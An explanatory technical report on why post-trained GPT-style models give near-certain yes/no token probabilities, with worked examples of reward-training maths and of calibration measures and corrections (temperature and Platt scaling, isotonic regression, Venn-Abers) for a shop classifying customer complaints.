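GPT models do not always give extreme probabilities. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable*, gave GPT-4.1 ten short tasks such as "Flip a coin" and "Pick a card from a deck of playing cards". They ran each task five times unchanged and five times with an added instruction to be fair or choose at random. The table shows the average probability that GPT-4.1 gave to the result it wrote in seven of the tasks.

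| Task | Correct probability | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, told to be fair or random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Die roll | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Roulette | 0.026 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Bingo ball | 0.013 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

GPT-4.1 output heads in all ten simulated coin flips and a four in all ten simulated die rolls. It could state the correct odds, but this did not affect the probability of the token it wrote. When the researchers asked in a chat how likely a four had been, it answered one in six.

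For rock, paper, scissors and for most tasks with dozens of possible results, GPT-4.1's probabilities were moderate or low but still well above the correct values, so it was overconfident there too, though less so. The averages are rough because each task was run five times, and many of the results take several tokens, which makes them harder to compare with a single "Yes" or "No". The coin flip is the only task with two possible results, like a yes/no question, and it had the most extreme probability.

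Real yes/no questions can also produce intermediate scores, as the cashew apple question did with GPT-4o, but such scores seem to be the minority in classification. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), between 65% and 94% of the token-based scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o mini were above 0.99.

A score of 0.6 from a GPT model is unusual and suggests that the case was harder for the model than most. The correct answer could still be yes in far more or far fewer than 60% of such cases.

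### Gaps in the evidence on GPT models

Few of the studies on GPT models have compared the models' token probabilities with correct answers, so the evidence is limited. The table shows which tests covered each model.

| Model | Compared with correct answers | Compared with known odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo | Yes, multiple-choice questions | Yes |
| GPT-4 | Yes, before and after post-training | No |
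| GPT-4o | Yes, but after written reasoning | Yes |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes, when judging proposed answers | Yes |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | No | No |

For GPT-5.2, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report only the difference in calibration error between the two turns, which was 0.077 for the true/false question. They do not give the error for either turn, so it is unclear how well calibrated GPT-5.2 is.

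GPT-4 is the only GPT model for which anyone has published a comparison with its base version. The claim that later GPT models also became overconfident during post-training is inferred from GPT-4 and open-weight models. This inference is reasonable because the pattern appears in models from several companies, but the size of the effect varies too much between models to estimate it for later GPT models. In the six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, post-training and the chat template together raised the calibration error by 0.05 to 0.36. The evidence that the template contributes little comes only from open-weight models.

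Almost nothing is known about the token probabilities of models that hide them, such as o3 and GPT-6 Astra. The closest available evidence comes from gpt-oss, which puts nearly all the probability on its answer token once it has finished reasoning. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss, so these models may behave the same way, but only OpenAI can check.

Researchers can still ask these models to state a confidence, as Michael and colleagues did with o3, but the answer reveals little about the hidden probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 rated its confidence on a scale of a few fixed levels, and its calibration varied between them. Its confidence was within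 0.008 of its accuracy at the highest level, but the gap was 0.5 at the worst level.

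## Why post-training pushes answers towards 0 and 1

Base models are usually better calibrated than the assistants built from them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues traced most of the difference to post-training itself, not the chat template. This is probably because pretraining favors probabilities that match how often each token occurs, while reward training favors writing the answer most likely to be rewarded.

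### Why base models tend to be calibrated

During pretraining, the developer adjusts the model to reduce its log loss on the token that actually came next. Suppose the training text contains many similar customer messages, each followed by the question "Is this a complaint?" and an answer. The answer is "Yes" for 70% of them, and the model can't tell which ones. If it gives "Yes" a probability of q every time, its average loss is

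loss = −0.7 × ln(q) − 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to "Yes" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

For any true frequency p, the slope of the loss is (q − p) / (q × (1 − q)). The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest when q equals p. Extreme overconfidence raises the loss sharply. In this example, the loss at q = 0.99 is twice the loss at q = 0.50, which treats yes and no as equally likely.

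This shows which probability is best, but not that training finds it. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) examined when training should find it. They proved that a model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment to that confidence would reduce the loss. For example, if a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce the loss. They assume that pretraining leaves no such easy improvements, which is plausible, but they have only partial proofs of it.

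The argument applies only if the developer trained the model with log loss and the test questions resemble the training text. The model must also be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. This is easy for one-word yes/no answers because the first token is the answer, but a model that reasons first often cannot predict which answer it will reach.

Nakkiran and colleagues expect the argument to fail for questions about popular misconceptions, because the training text often repeats the misconception. But Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models could be well calibrated even on such questions if the prompt labelled the possible answers with letters. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", calibration got much worse. So a base model's scores also need checking, particularly with an unusual prompt.

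Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory in more than 650 experiments on maths and trivia questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times and used the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models that answered without reasoning were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

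### How reward training changes the log-odds

In reward training, the model writes replies, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and the developer adjusts the model to get higher rewards. The developer usually subtracts a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the model can end up writing a narrow set of replies that exploit errors in the scoring system.

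For a yes/no question, let s₀ be the starting yes-score, s the new one, and R(yes) and R(no) the average rewards for the two answers. Training tries to maximise

s × R(yes) + (1 − s) × R(no) − β × [s × ln(s / s₀) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s) / (1 − s₀))]

The slope of this expression with respect to s is

R(yes) − R(no) − β × (new log-odds − old log-odds)

The maximum is where the slope is zero, so

new log-odds = old log-odds + (R(yes) − R(no)) / β

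The difference in rewards pushes the log-odds away from their starting value, and the penalty pulls them back in proportion to how far they have moved. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same pull for training in which every answer is either good or bad. The formula is a special case of a more general result. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(reward / β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that no other set of probabilities does better.

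Suppose right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, β is 0.1, and the starting model is calibrated. Among messages with a starting score of 0.70, "Yes" is right 70% of the time and "No" 30%, so their average rewards are 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing the difference of 0.4 by β gives 4, so the log-odds rise from 0.85 to 4.85. This raises the score from 0.70 to 0.992, although still only 70% of these messages are complaints.

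| Starting score | Old log-odds | Difference in rewards | New log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.85 | −0.4 | −4.85 | 0.008 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 2.41 | 0.917 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 4.85 | 0.992 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.8 | 10.20 | 0.99996 |

For messages that started at 0.90, the new score implies about one mistake in 27,000, but the model is still wrong on about one in ten of them. A larger β changes scores much less: with a β of 1, a starting score of 0.70 would rise only to 0.78.

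The formula keeps the messages in the same order by score, because the old log-odds and the difference in rewards, 2 × s₀ − 1, both rise with the starting score. A score of 0.5 doesn't change, so decisions made with a threshold of 0.5 don't change either.

The formula also helps explain why Kadavath and colleagues could largely fix the calibration of their reward-trained models by dividing the logits by 2.5. With a β of 0.3, the formula multiplies the log-odds of starting scores between 0.60 and 0.90 by 2.2 to 2.6, which dividing by 2.5 would roughly undo. The comparison is rough because their experiment rewarded helpful and harmless replies, not right answers. They had expected poor calibration, since reward training tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. They also mention an earlier test of gender bias, in which reward-trained models scored much like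 a base model run at a lower temperature.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The worked example assumes that the model can't distinguish between messages with the same starting score. In practice, it may learn to tell complaints from other messages during training, which would improve the ranking. The formula alone would not change accuracy, but post-training raised accuracy in the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues.

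The example also assumes that rewards depend only on whether the answer is right. Suppose one message starts at 0.70 and another at 0.80, but the scoring system undervalues "Yes" for the second because its wording is polite. If the reward for "Yes" exceeds the reward for "No" by 0.4 for the first message and 0.2 for the second, the new scores are 0.992 and 0.967, so the first message now scores higher than the second.

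*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) states that results of this kind also assume that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the best set. Real models use the same parameters for every question, so training can't set the log-odds for each question separately. Most training replies are also much longer than one word, so changes in yes/no scores are partly a side effect of training on other tasks.

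*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't represent the ideal probabilities. If β is small, even a slight increase in the share of correct answers can outweigh the penalty for moving far from the starting model. The easiest way to get that increase is to put nearly all the probability on a single correct output. This prediction is qualitative, and it matters most for long outputs, because a model can easily give a single token any probability. The same tendency might still carry over to short answers.

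*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward pushes a model towards a single answer, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure. If 70% of messages are complaints, a model that always says "Yes" is right in 70% of cases, while a model that says "Yes" at random 70% of the time is right in 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which leads the model to choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In this example, the rewards for "Yes" and "No" are 0.7 and 0.3, so the yes-score would stay at 0.70.

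### Preference collapse

Developers often train a model on people's choices between two replies, not on right and wrong answers. A common method gives each reply a reward, so that the difference between two replies' rewards equals the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. If 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, the difference is 0.85. Suppose the starting model finds both replies equally likely and β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from that model, is 0.1. The new log-odds of A are then 0.85/0.1 = 8.5, so the model chooses A over B 99.98% of the time although 30% of people prefer B, an effect known as preference collapse.

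With a β of 1 and the same equal start, the model would choose A 70% of the time, matching people's preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proves that the standard penalty does not produce this match in general. It proposes a term that rewards variety instead, but applying that term directly produced unnatural text, so the paper applies it only to meaningful replies.

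In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) propose that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions. They suggest that a model that has learned to favour one of two replies too strongly also puts too much probability on one option, whether or not it is correct.

A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B by Nakkiran and colleagues fits this explanation. They tested the base model, a version fine-tuned on example replies, and a version trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and no separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that preference training caused the miscalibration in this model, but it doesn't show that preference collapse was the mechanism.

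Preference training does not always have such a large effect. Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose four models with poor calibration. They left out Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, partly because its calibration was decent in their tests.

### Reward models that prefer confident replies

Many developers use a reward model, a separate model that learns from people's choices and then scores replies. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give higher scores to confident replies. They took pairs of replies, one that people had preferred and one they had rejected, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to copies of each. The reward models consistently scored a copy with high confidence (7 to 10) above a copy of the same reply with low confidence (0 to 3), even when people had rejected the reply.

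They then changed the reward models to give higher scores for high confidence in good replies and low confidence in bad ones. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were better calibrated after training with these reward models than after ordinary reward training. On a set of school maths problems, the calibration error of Llama 3 8B fell by 6.44 percentage points, and its accuracy rose by 2.73 points.

To check that the correction was responsible, Leng and colleagues also trained a version with the same requests for confidence but the original reward model. That version was less well calibrated, which is good evidence that biased rewards cause overconfidence in the confidence scores that models write.

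However, the shop's yes-scores come from token probabilities, not from confidence levels that the model writes. A preference for confident replies might favour "Yes" and "No" over "It depends". If both answers get the same bonus, it cancels out when R(no) is subtracted from R(yes), so in the idealised formula it would increase the answer mass but leave the yes-score unchanged. The bias that Leng and colleagues found therefore probably explains overconfident percentages better than it explains extreme yes-scores.

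### Fine-tuning on single correct answers

Before reward training, developers usually fine-tune the base model on example questions, each with one good answer and no probability attached. Fine-tuning normally uses log loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs. If 70 of 100 similar messages have the label "Yes" and 30 have "No", the best probability for "Yes" on such messages is 0.70.

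This changes if the model memorises the examples, because the loss on a memorised example is lowest when the model gives its answer a probability of 1. Nakkiran and colleagues use a similar point to explain why image classifiers are sometimes severely overconfident. Developers of image classifiers often continue training after the loss on new images has started to rise, because they care more about accuracy than loss. Developers of language models usually stop before the loss on new text starts to rise.

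Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their four overconfident models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, each with a single correct letter. The table shows the calibration error before and after fine-tuning, on new questions from the same sources and on a different question set.

| Model | Same sources: before | Same sources: after | Different set: before | Different set: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.069 |
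| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.042 |

The error fell in every case, and accuracy rose slightly. So training on single correct answers doesn't have to make a model overconfident, and can reduce overconfidence. These results don't show what caused the overconfidence, since the training could reduce it whatever the cause.

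But when Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a model more intensively, training it on the text of the questions as well as the answers and without any correction for calibration, it reached 90% accuracy but was poorly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning and synthetic training data were the main causes of poor calibration. So fine-tuning may contribute to the problem in some models, depending on the data and the amount of training.

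### Choosing an answer or stating a belief

Wagner and Abend question whether extreme probabilities are a fault. If a coin lands on heads 70% of the time, someone who wants to guess the next toss correctly as often as possible should always say heads. If a model does the same, its probability of writing "Heads" is 100%, even if it represents the odds correctly. Its token probability then reflects which answer it should give, not how likely that answer is to be right.

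The token probability would equal the chance of heads only if the model estimated the odds correctly and answered at random in proportion to that estimate. Training for accuracy discourages such random answering even if the estimate is right. Wagner and Abend therefore call the usual complaint about overconfidence a "category error", and recommend asking the model to write out a probability instead.

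Another example is the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet". If a model is continuing the sentence, its probability for "are" should match how often that word follows in its training text. If a user instead asks which word is most likely to follow, the model's probability for "are" should be close to 1, provided "are" is the most common continuation.

This explains why an assistant might give extreme probabilities, but the form of the question can't be the whole cause. Calibration tests also put questions to base models, whose probabilities usually match their accuracy. This may be because the models learned from texts such as exam papers, where the writer usually knew the answer. Reward training is more likely to teach a model to give its best guess, because it rewards individual answers rather than whole sets of probabilities.

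Token probabilities can still help separate right answers from wrong ones after post-training pushes them towards 0 and 1. In the tests by Plaut and colleagues, wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities. This may be because the new log-odds in the reward formula still depend on the starting score. A message that started at 0.90 ends up with a higher score than one that started at 0.70, even though both final scores are close to 1.

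### What is known about the cause in GPT models

OpenAI has not published enough about its training to establish why any particular GPT model is overconfident. Its GPT-4 report compares calibration only before and after all of post-training, so it can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and reward training. To separate them, researchers would need token probabilities from the same model after each stage, on the same labelled questions. Nakkiran and colleagues could make such a comparison for Mistral 7B because all three versions were publicly available.

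Even that would not show which part of reward training was responsible. Researchers would also need to know what OpenAI rewarded, whether it penalized moving away from the starting model, and how large β was. The formula and the results from open-weight models make reward training the most likely main cause, but this is still an inference for GPT models.

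## Measuring and correcting calibration

The shop can correct scores that are too extreme without knowing which part of training caused them. It needs messages that people have labelled, a measure of how far the scores are from the labels, and a formula that turns each raw score into a corrected one. It should fit the formula on some of the labelled messages and test it on others, because a formula nearly always looks good on the messages it was fitted to.

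Suppose the model has scored ten messages and a clerk has labelled them. Ten is far too few for real use, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

| Message | Yes-score | Log-odds | Complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9997 | 8.11 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.9994 | 7.42 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.999 | 6.91 | No |
| 4 | 0.99 | 4.60 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.95 | 2.94 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.62 | No |
| 7 | 0.35 | −0.62 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.02 | −3.89 | No |
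| 9 | 0.01 | −4.60 | No |
| 10 | 0.001 | −6.91 | No |

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, the shop sorts the messages into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width. Each bin becomes one point, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of complaints on the vertical axis. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin are too high.

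The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of messages in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (messages in bin / all messages) × |average score − share of complaints|

| Bin | Messages | Average score | Share of complaints | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 5 | 0.988 | 0.80 | 0.094 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.065 |
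| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.065 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 3 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.003 |

The contributions add up to 0.227. Eight of the ten messages are in the two end bins, which is typical of GPT models, so the middle of the diagram depends on very few cases. A bin with one message always has a share of 0 or 1, whatever the true frequency. The top bin groups 0.95 with 0.9997, although the odds differ by a factor of 175. Bins with equal numbers of messages help with both problems, but tied scores still have to share a bin.

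The ECE also depends on the number of bins. With two bins, split at 0.5, the ECE of the ten scores is 0.221. With a single bin it is 0.097, because scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low. Giovannotti and Gammerman used 10 bins and Weng and colleagues used 15, so their figures are at best roughly comparable.

A low ECE does not mean that the scores are useful. For comparison, Weng and colleagues gave every image the same score, 0.403. This constant score had an ECE of 0.022 on one dataset and 0.026 on the other, far lower than the 0.109 and 0.163 they got by averaging 15 prompts.

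### Brier score, log loss and AUC

The Brier score and log loss don't use bins. Let s be the yes-score, and let y be 1 for a complaint and 0 for any other message.

- Brier score = average of (s − y)²
- Log loss = average of −[y × ln(s) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − s)]

Lower scores are better for both. They are proper scoring rules, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best score on average. Each reflects both calibration and the ability to tell complaints from other messages.

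The AUC, also written AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures only ranking. The shop pairs every complaint with every other message and counts how often the complaint scores higher, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = (pairs in the right order + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

The ten messages form 25 pairs, and 21 are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.84.

| Measure | Raw scores | 0.5 for every message |
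|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.227 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.25 |
| Log loss | 0.910 | 0.693 |
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.5 |

The model's log loss is worse than that of a constant 0.5, mostly because of message 3. That confident error adds 6.91, or 76% of the total over all ten messages. It also makes up 54% of the total Brier score, but a single error can add at most 1 to that total. Log loss has no upper limit, and a wrong answer with a score of exactly 0 or 1 makes it infinite. Real models have the same problem. In all 14 of Weng and colleagues' combinations of model and dataset, the prompt with the median log loss did worse than a constant 0.5.

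This sensitivity can lead to choosing a bad prompt. For two of the models tested, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the prompt with the lowest log loss on the training data had an AUC of 0.43 and 0.37 respectively, which is worse than guessing. With Qwen, this prompt was wrong on 58.7% of the training examples, compared with 30.8% for a typical prompt. It still had the lowest log loss because only 28.9% of its errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with about 70% for a typical prompt. So the shop should check the AUC before it picks a prompt by log loss.

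Rounding affects the AUC because it creates ties. With two decimal places, messages 1, 2 and 3 all score 1.00, so messages 1 and 2 no longer rank above message 3, and the AUC falls from 0.84 to 0.80. Rounding can also make the ranking look better than it is. If message 3 had the highest score, the exact AUC would be 0.76, and rounding would raise it to 0.80. Calculating the AUC from the log-odds avoids both errors.

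### Yes-scores and confidence in the chosen answer

Published ECE values are often calculated from the model's confidence in its chosen answer, which is the larger of s and 1 − s. The shop needs the version above, which compares yes-scores with the share of complaints.

The ECE of the confidence and the ECE of the yes-scores can differ a lot. In the earlier example of 200 messages, all judged with a confidence of 0.9, the ECE of the confidence is 0. The ECE of the yes-scores is 0.10, because only 80% of the messages scored 0.9 are complaints, and none of those scored 0.1 are.

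If a model's yes-scores are calibrated, its confidence is too. For example, if 90% of messages scored 0.9 and 10% of messages scored 0.1 are complaints, the chosen answer is right 90% of the time in both groups. But calibrated confidence does not guarantee calibrated yes-scores, so a model with a low published ECE may still lean towards yes or no if the ECE was calculated from confidence.

### Temperature scaling

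Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by the same number:

corrected log-odds = log-odds / T

The shop chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on its labelled messages. A computer finds this T almost instantly, because the log loss has only one minimum when plotted against 1/T. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularized the method and found that it was the simplest and often the most effective.

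Message 3 has a score of 0.999 and log-odds of 6.91. With a T of 2.5, the value that largely fixed the calibration of Anthropic's reward-trained models in 2022, the log-odds fall to 2.76 and the score to 0.941. Since the message is not a complaint, its log loss falls from 6.91 to 2.82. The loss on correct answers rises slightly. If the message had been a complaint, its loss would have risen from 0.001 to 0.061.

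Over all ten messages, a T of 2.5 lowers the log loss from 0.910 to 0.538 and the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.165. The AUC stays at 0.84, since dividing by a positive number doesn't change how the messages are ranked. But the ECE rises from 0.227 to 0.272. The scores now occupy seven bins instead of four, and five of them contain a single message. On a small sample, the ECE can get worse even when the probabilities improve.

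In *CalArena*, a large comparison of correction methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) judge a correction by how much it improves the Brier score. A correction uses only the model's score, not the message, so it can't add information about which messages are complaints. Any improvement in the Brier score on new data must therefore come from better calibration. They prefer the Brier score to log loss because log loss can be infinite.

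A few confident errors largely determine T. For the ten messages, the best T is about 3.7, but without message 3 it would be about 1.3. The number of labels the shop needs therefore depends on how many errors they contain. If all log-odds are 6 or −6 and the right T is 2.5, the model is wrong on 8.3% of messages. A sample of 100 should then contain about 8 errors, but it could easily contain 5 or 12 by chance, giving a T of 2.0 or 3.0. A sample of 1,000 should contain about 83 errors, and a plausible range of 66 to 100 gives a T between 2.3 and 2.7.

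A temperature T cannot correct a lean towards yes, because it never moves a score across 0.5. If 100 messages score 0.80 but only 40 of them are complaints, no value of T can bring their scores down to 0.40.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling adds an offset, b, to the slope:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is the special case where b is 0. The slope a then equals 1/T. The shop can fit a and b with an ordinary logistic regression, using the log-odds as the only input and the clerk's labels as the outcome.

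For the 100 messages that score 0.80, the log-odds are 1.39, and the log-odds of the true share, 40%, are −0.41. An offset of −1.79 corrects them exactly. In practice, a model can be overconfident and lean towards yes at the same time. With a slope of 0.4, which corresponds to a T of 2.5, and an offset of −1, the scores would change like this:

| Raw score | Temperature only | Slope and offset |
|---|---|---|
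| 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.854 |
| 0.65 | 0.562 | 0.320 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.269 |
| 0.02 | 0.174 | 0.072 |

The message at 0.65 changes from a yes to a no. A corrected score of 0.5 now corresponds to a raw score of 0.924.

Platt scaling preserves the ranking as long as the slope is positive. A negative slope means that complaints tend to score lower than other messages, usually because the program has swapped the labels.

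Some software applies the formula to the score itself instead of its log-odds. Berta and colleagues tested both approaches, using scikit-learn, a popular Python library, for the plain scores. On one set of 832 tests, scikit-learn's version gave worse probabilities on average than no correction. The difference matters especially for saturated scores, because 0.99 and 0.9999 are almost equal as plain numbers but have log-odds of 4.6 and 9.2.

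The formula fails when a single slope doesn't suit the whole range, for example if the model's high scores are far too high but its low scores are accurate. Beta calibration handles that case with separate slopes for ln(s) and ln(1 − s), plus an offset. If the two slopes are equal, it reduces to Platt scaling.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of a complaint never falls as the raw score rises. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the lowest Brier score against the labels.

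The procedure starts with the messages sorted by score, each given a value of 1 if it is a complaint and 0 otherwise. From message 10 up to message 1, the values are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the program replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging groups this way until no value is higher than the next.

| Messages | Raw scores | Corrected score |
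|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 0.001 to 0.02 | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.95 to 0.999 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.9994 and 0.9997 | 1 |

In this example, the method corrects scores from 0.95 to 0.999, which are much too high, without needing a formula. But it gives messages 3, 4 and 5 the same score, so no threshold can separate them any more. It also gives a corrected score of 1 based on only two messages. If the next message with a raw score of 0.9998 is not a complaint, the log loss will be infinite.

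*Random Forest Calibration* (2025) describes a general trade-off in which isotonic regression avoids the error of assuming the wrong shape but is more likely to fit noise in the sample. More labels reduce that risk gradually. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites a result from a related problem, estimating treatment effects, in which the calibration error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3) for n cases. At that rate, the shop would need eight times as many labels to cut the error to a quarter.

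### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction runs isotonic regression twice for each new message and gives a range instead of a single number. For a new message with a score of 0.97, the shop would do the following.

1. Add the message to the ten labelled ones as if it were not a complaint, and run isotonic regression. The new message gets a corrected score of 0.50, called p₀.
2. Add it as if it were a complaint, and run isotonic regression again. The new message now gets 0.75, called p₁.
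3. If a single number is necessary, combine the two as p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), which is 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60.

The range is wider when the labels give less information about scores near 0.97. Here one extra label changes the result by 0.25, because there are only ten others. With thousands of labels, the two ends of the range are usually close together. The combined score can never be exactly 0 or 1, so the log loss is always finite. For example, a message with a score of 0.9999 would get a range of 0.67 to 1 and a combined score of 0.75.

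The method also mathematically guarantees that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated, although identifying which one requires the true label. The guarantee holds if the labelled and new messages come from the same mix, so that their order carries no information. It no longer holds if what customers write about changes.

Giovannotti and Gammerman tested Venn-Abers prediction on Llama 2 7B with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. They used 2,541 labelled questions to fit the correction and 10,156 to test it. For comparison, they tried a wide range of temperatures, with two spellings of the answer tokens and with probabilities over either the whole vocabulary or only "Yes" and "No".

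For the tokens with a leading space, the best temperature was about 1.8 with the whole vocabulary and about 33 with only the two answers. A temperature of 33 turns a score of 0.999 into 0.55, so the low ECE at that setting is probably due in large part to the scores barely differing from one another. For the tokens without a space, no temperature gave a low ECE with the whole vocabulary.

Venn-Abers prediction had a low ECE in every version at temperatures of 1 and above, and the AUC hardly changed. This stability makes sense because isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores, and changing the temperature doesn't affect that order when there are two answers. At temperatures below 1, all the methods did badly, possibly because many scores became too close to 0 or 1 to tell apart. A second test, on film reviews with 2,371 labels for fitting, gave similar results.

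### Choosing a correction

Smooth formulas have generally done best in large comparisons, though these mostly cover models other than language models. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 tests on models that classify images or rows of data. With two classes, the best methods on average were Platt scaling on log-odds, beta calibration and quadratic scaling, which adds a squared term to Platt's formula. Methods that sort scores into bins often lowered the ECE but made the Brier score worse. Ordinary isotonic regression did worse than a variant that joins its steps with sloping lines.

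Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, ranked the methods differently after testing them on 21 kinds of classifier for tables of data. Venn-Abers prediction reduced log loss by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Platt scaling improved log loss in only about half of the cases, and beta calibration in 67%. Part of the effect could come from the test's design, because setting labels aside for the correction left fewer for training the classifier. The shop doesn't have this problem because its language model is already trained.

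Correcting a model's calibration sometimes makes the model worse, as it often did with the strongest classifiers in Manokhin and Grønhaug's tests. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) explains that correcting a model that is already well calibrated only adds noise, and that temperature scaling does the least damage. Instruction-tuned language models are rarely well calibrated to begin with, but a base model might be.

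Weng and colleagues ran the test closest to the shop's situation, using scores from the first token. They compared temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and no correction on seven models, with 15 prompts for each model. They fitted each correction on four fifths of 8,109 labelled images, measured log loss on the remaining fifth, and rotated until every image had been used for testing. Platt scaling did best for five models and isotonic regression for two. Temperature scaling never did best, which suggests that an offset is often worth including.

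| Correction | What it can fix | Main weakness | Labels, as a rough guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Scores that are too extreme | Cannot fix a lean towards yes or no | 200 or more |
| Platt scaling | Extreme scores and a lean | One slope for the whole range | 300 or more |
| Isotonic regression | Any rising pattern | Creates ties and scores of 0 or 1 | 1,000 or more |
| Venn-Abers prediction | Any rising pattern, with a range | Wide ranges where labels are few | 1,000 or more |

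The label counts are rules of thumb. Giovannotti and Gammerman leave the minimum for Venn-Abers prediction open. The sample should also contain at least a few dozen each of complaints, other messages and mistakes by the model. Platt scaling on the log-odds is the sensible default for most shops.

A correction may not carry over to different data. On new images from the same dataset, the best corrected prompt had an average log loss of 0.546, and a corrected average of all 15 prompts had 0.566. On a second dataset, without refitting, the single prompt's log loss rose to 0.680, barely better than the constant score's 0.685. The corrected average's log loss rose less, to 0.651. If the shop expects its messages to change and can't label new ones, the extra requests for several prompts may be worthwhile. It should also refit the correction whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

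### When the share of complaints changes

If only 1% of messages are complaints, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them. The shop might therefore fit its correction on a sample in which half the messages are complaints. The corrected scores are right for that sample but much too high for ordinary messages.

Suppose a message has a corrected score of 0.94. In the special sample, 94 of every 100 messages with that score are complaints and six are not. In ordinary traffic, complaints are a fiftieth as common as in the sample (1% instead of 50%), and other messages are 1.98 times as common (99% instead of 50%). Multiplying by these ratios turns the 94 complaints into 1.88 and the six other messages into 11.88. Complaints therefore make up 1.88 / 13.76 of the total, or about 0.14.

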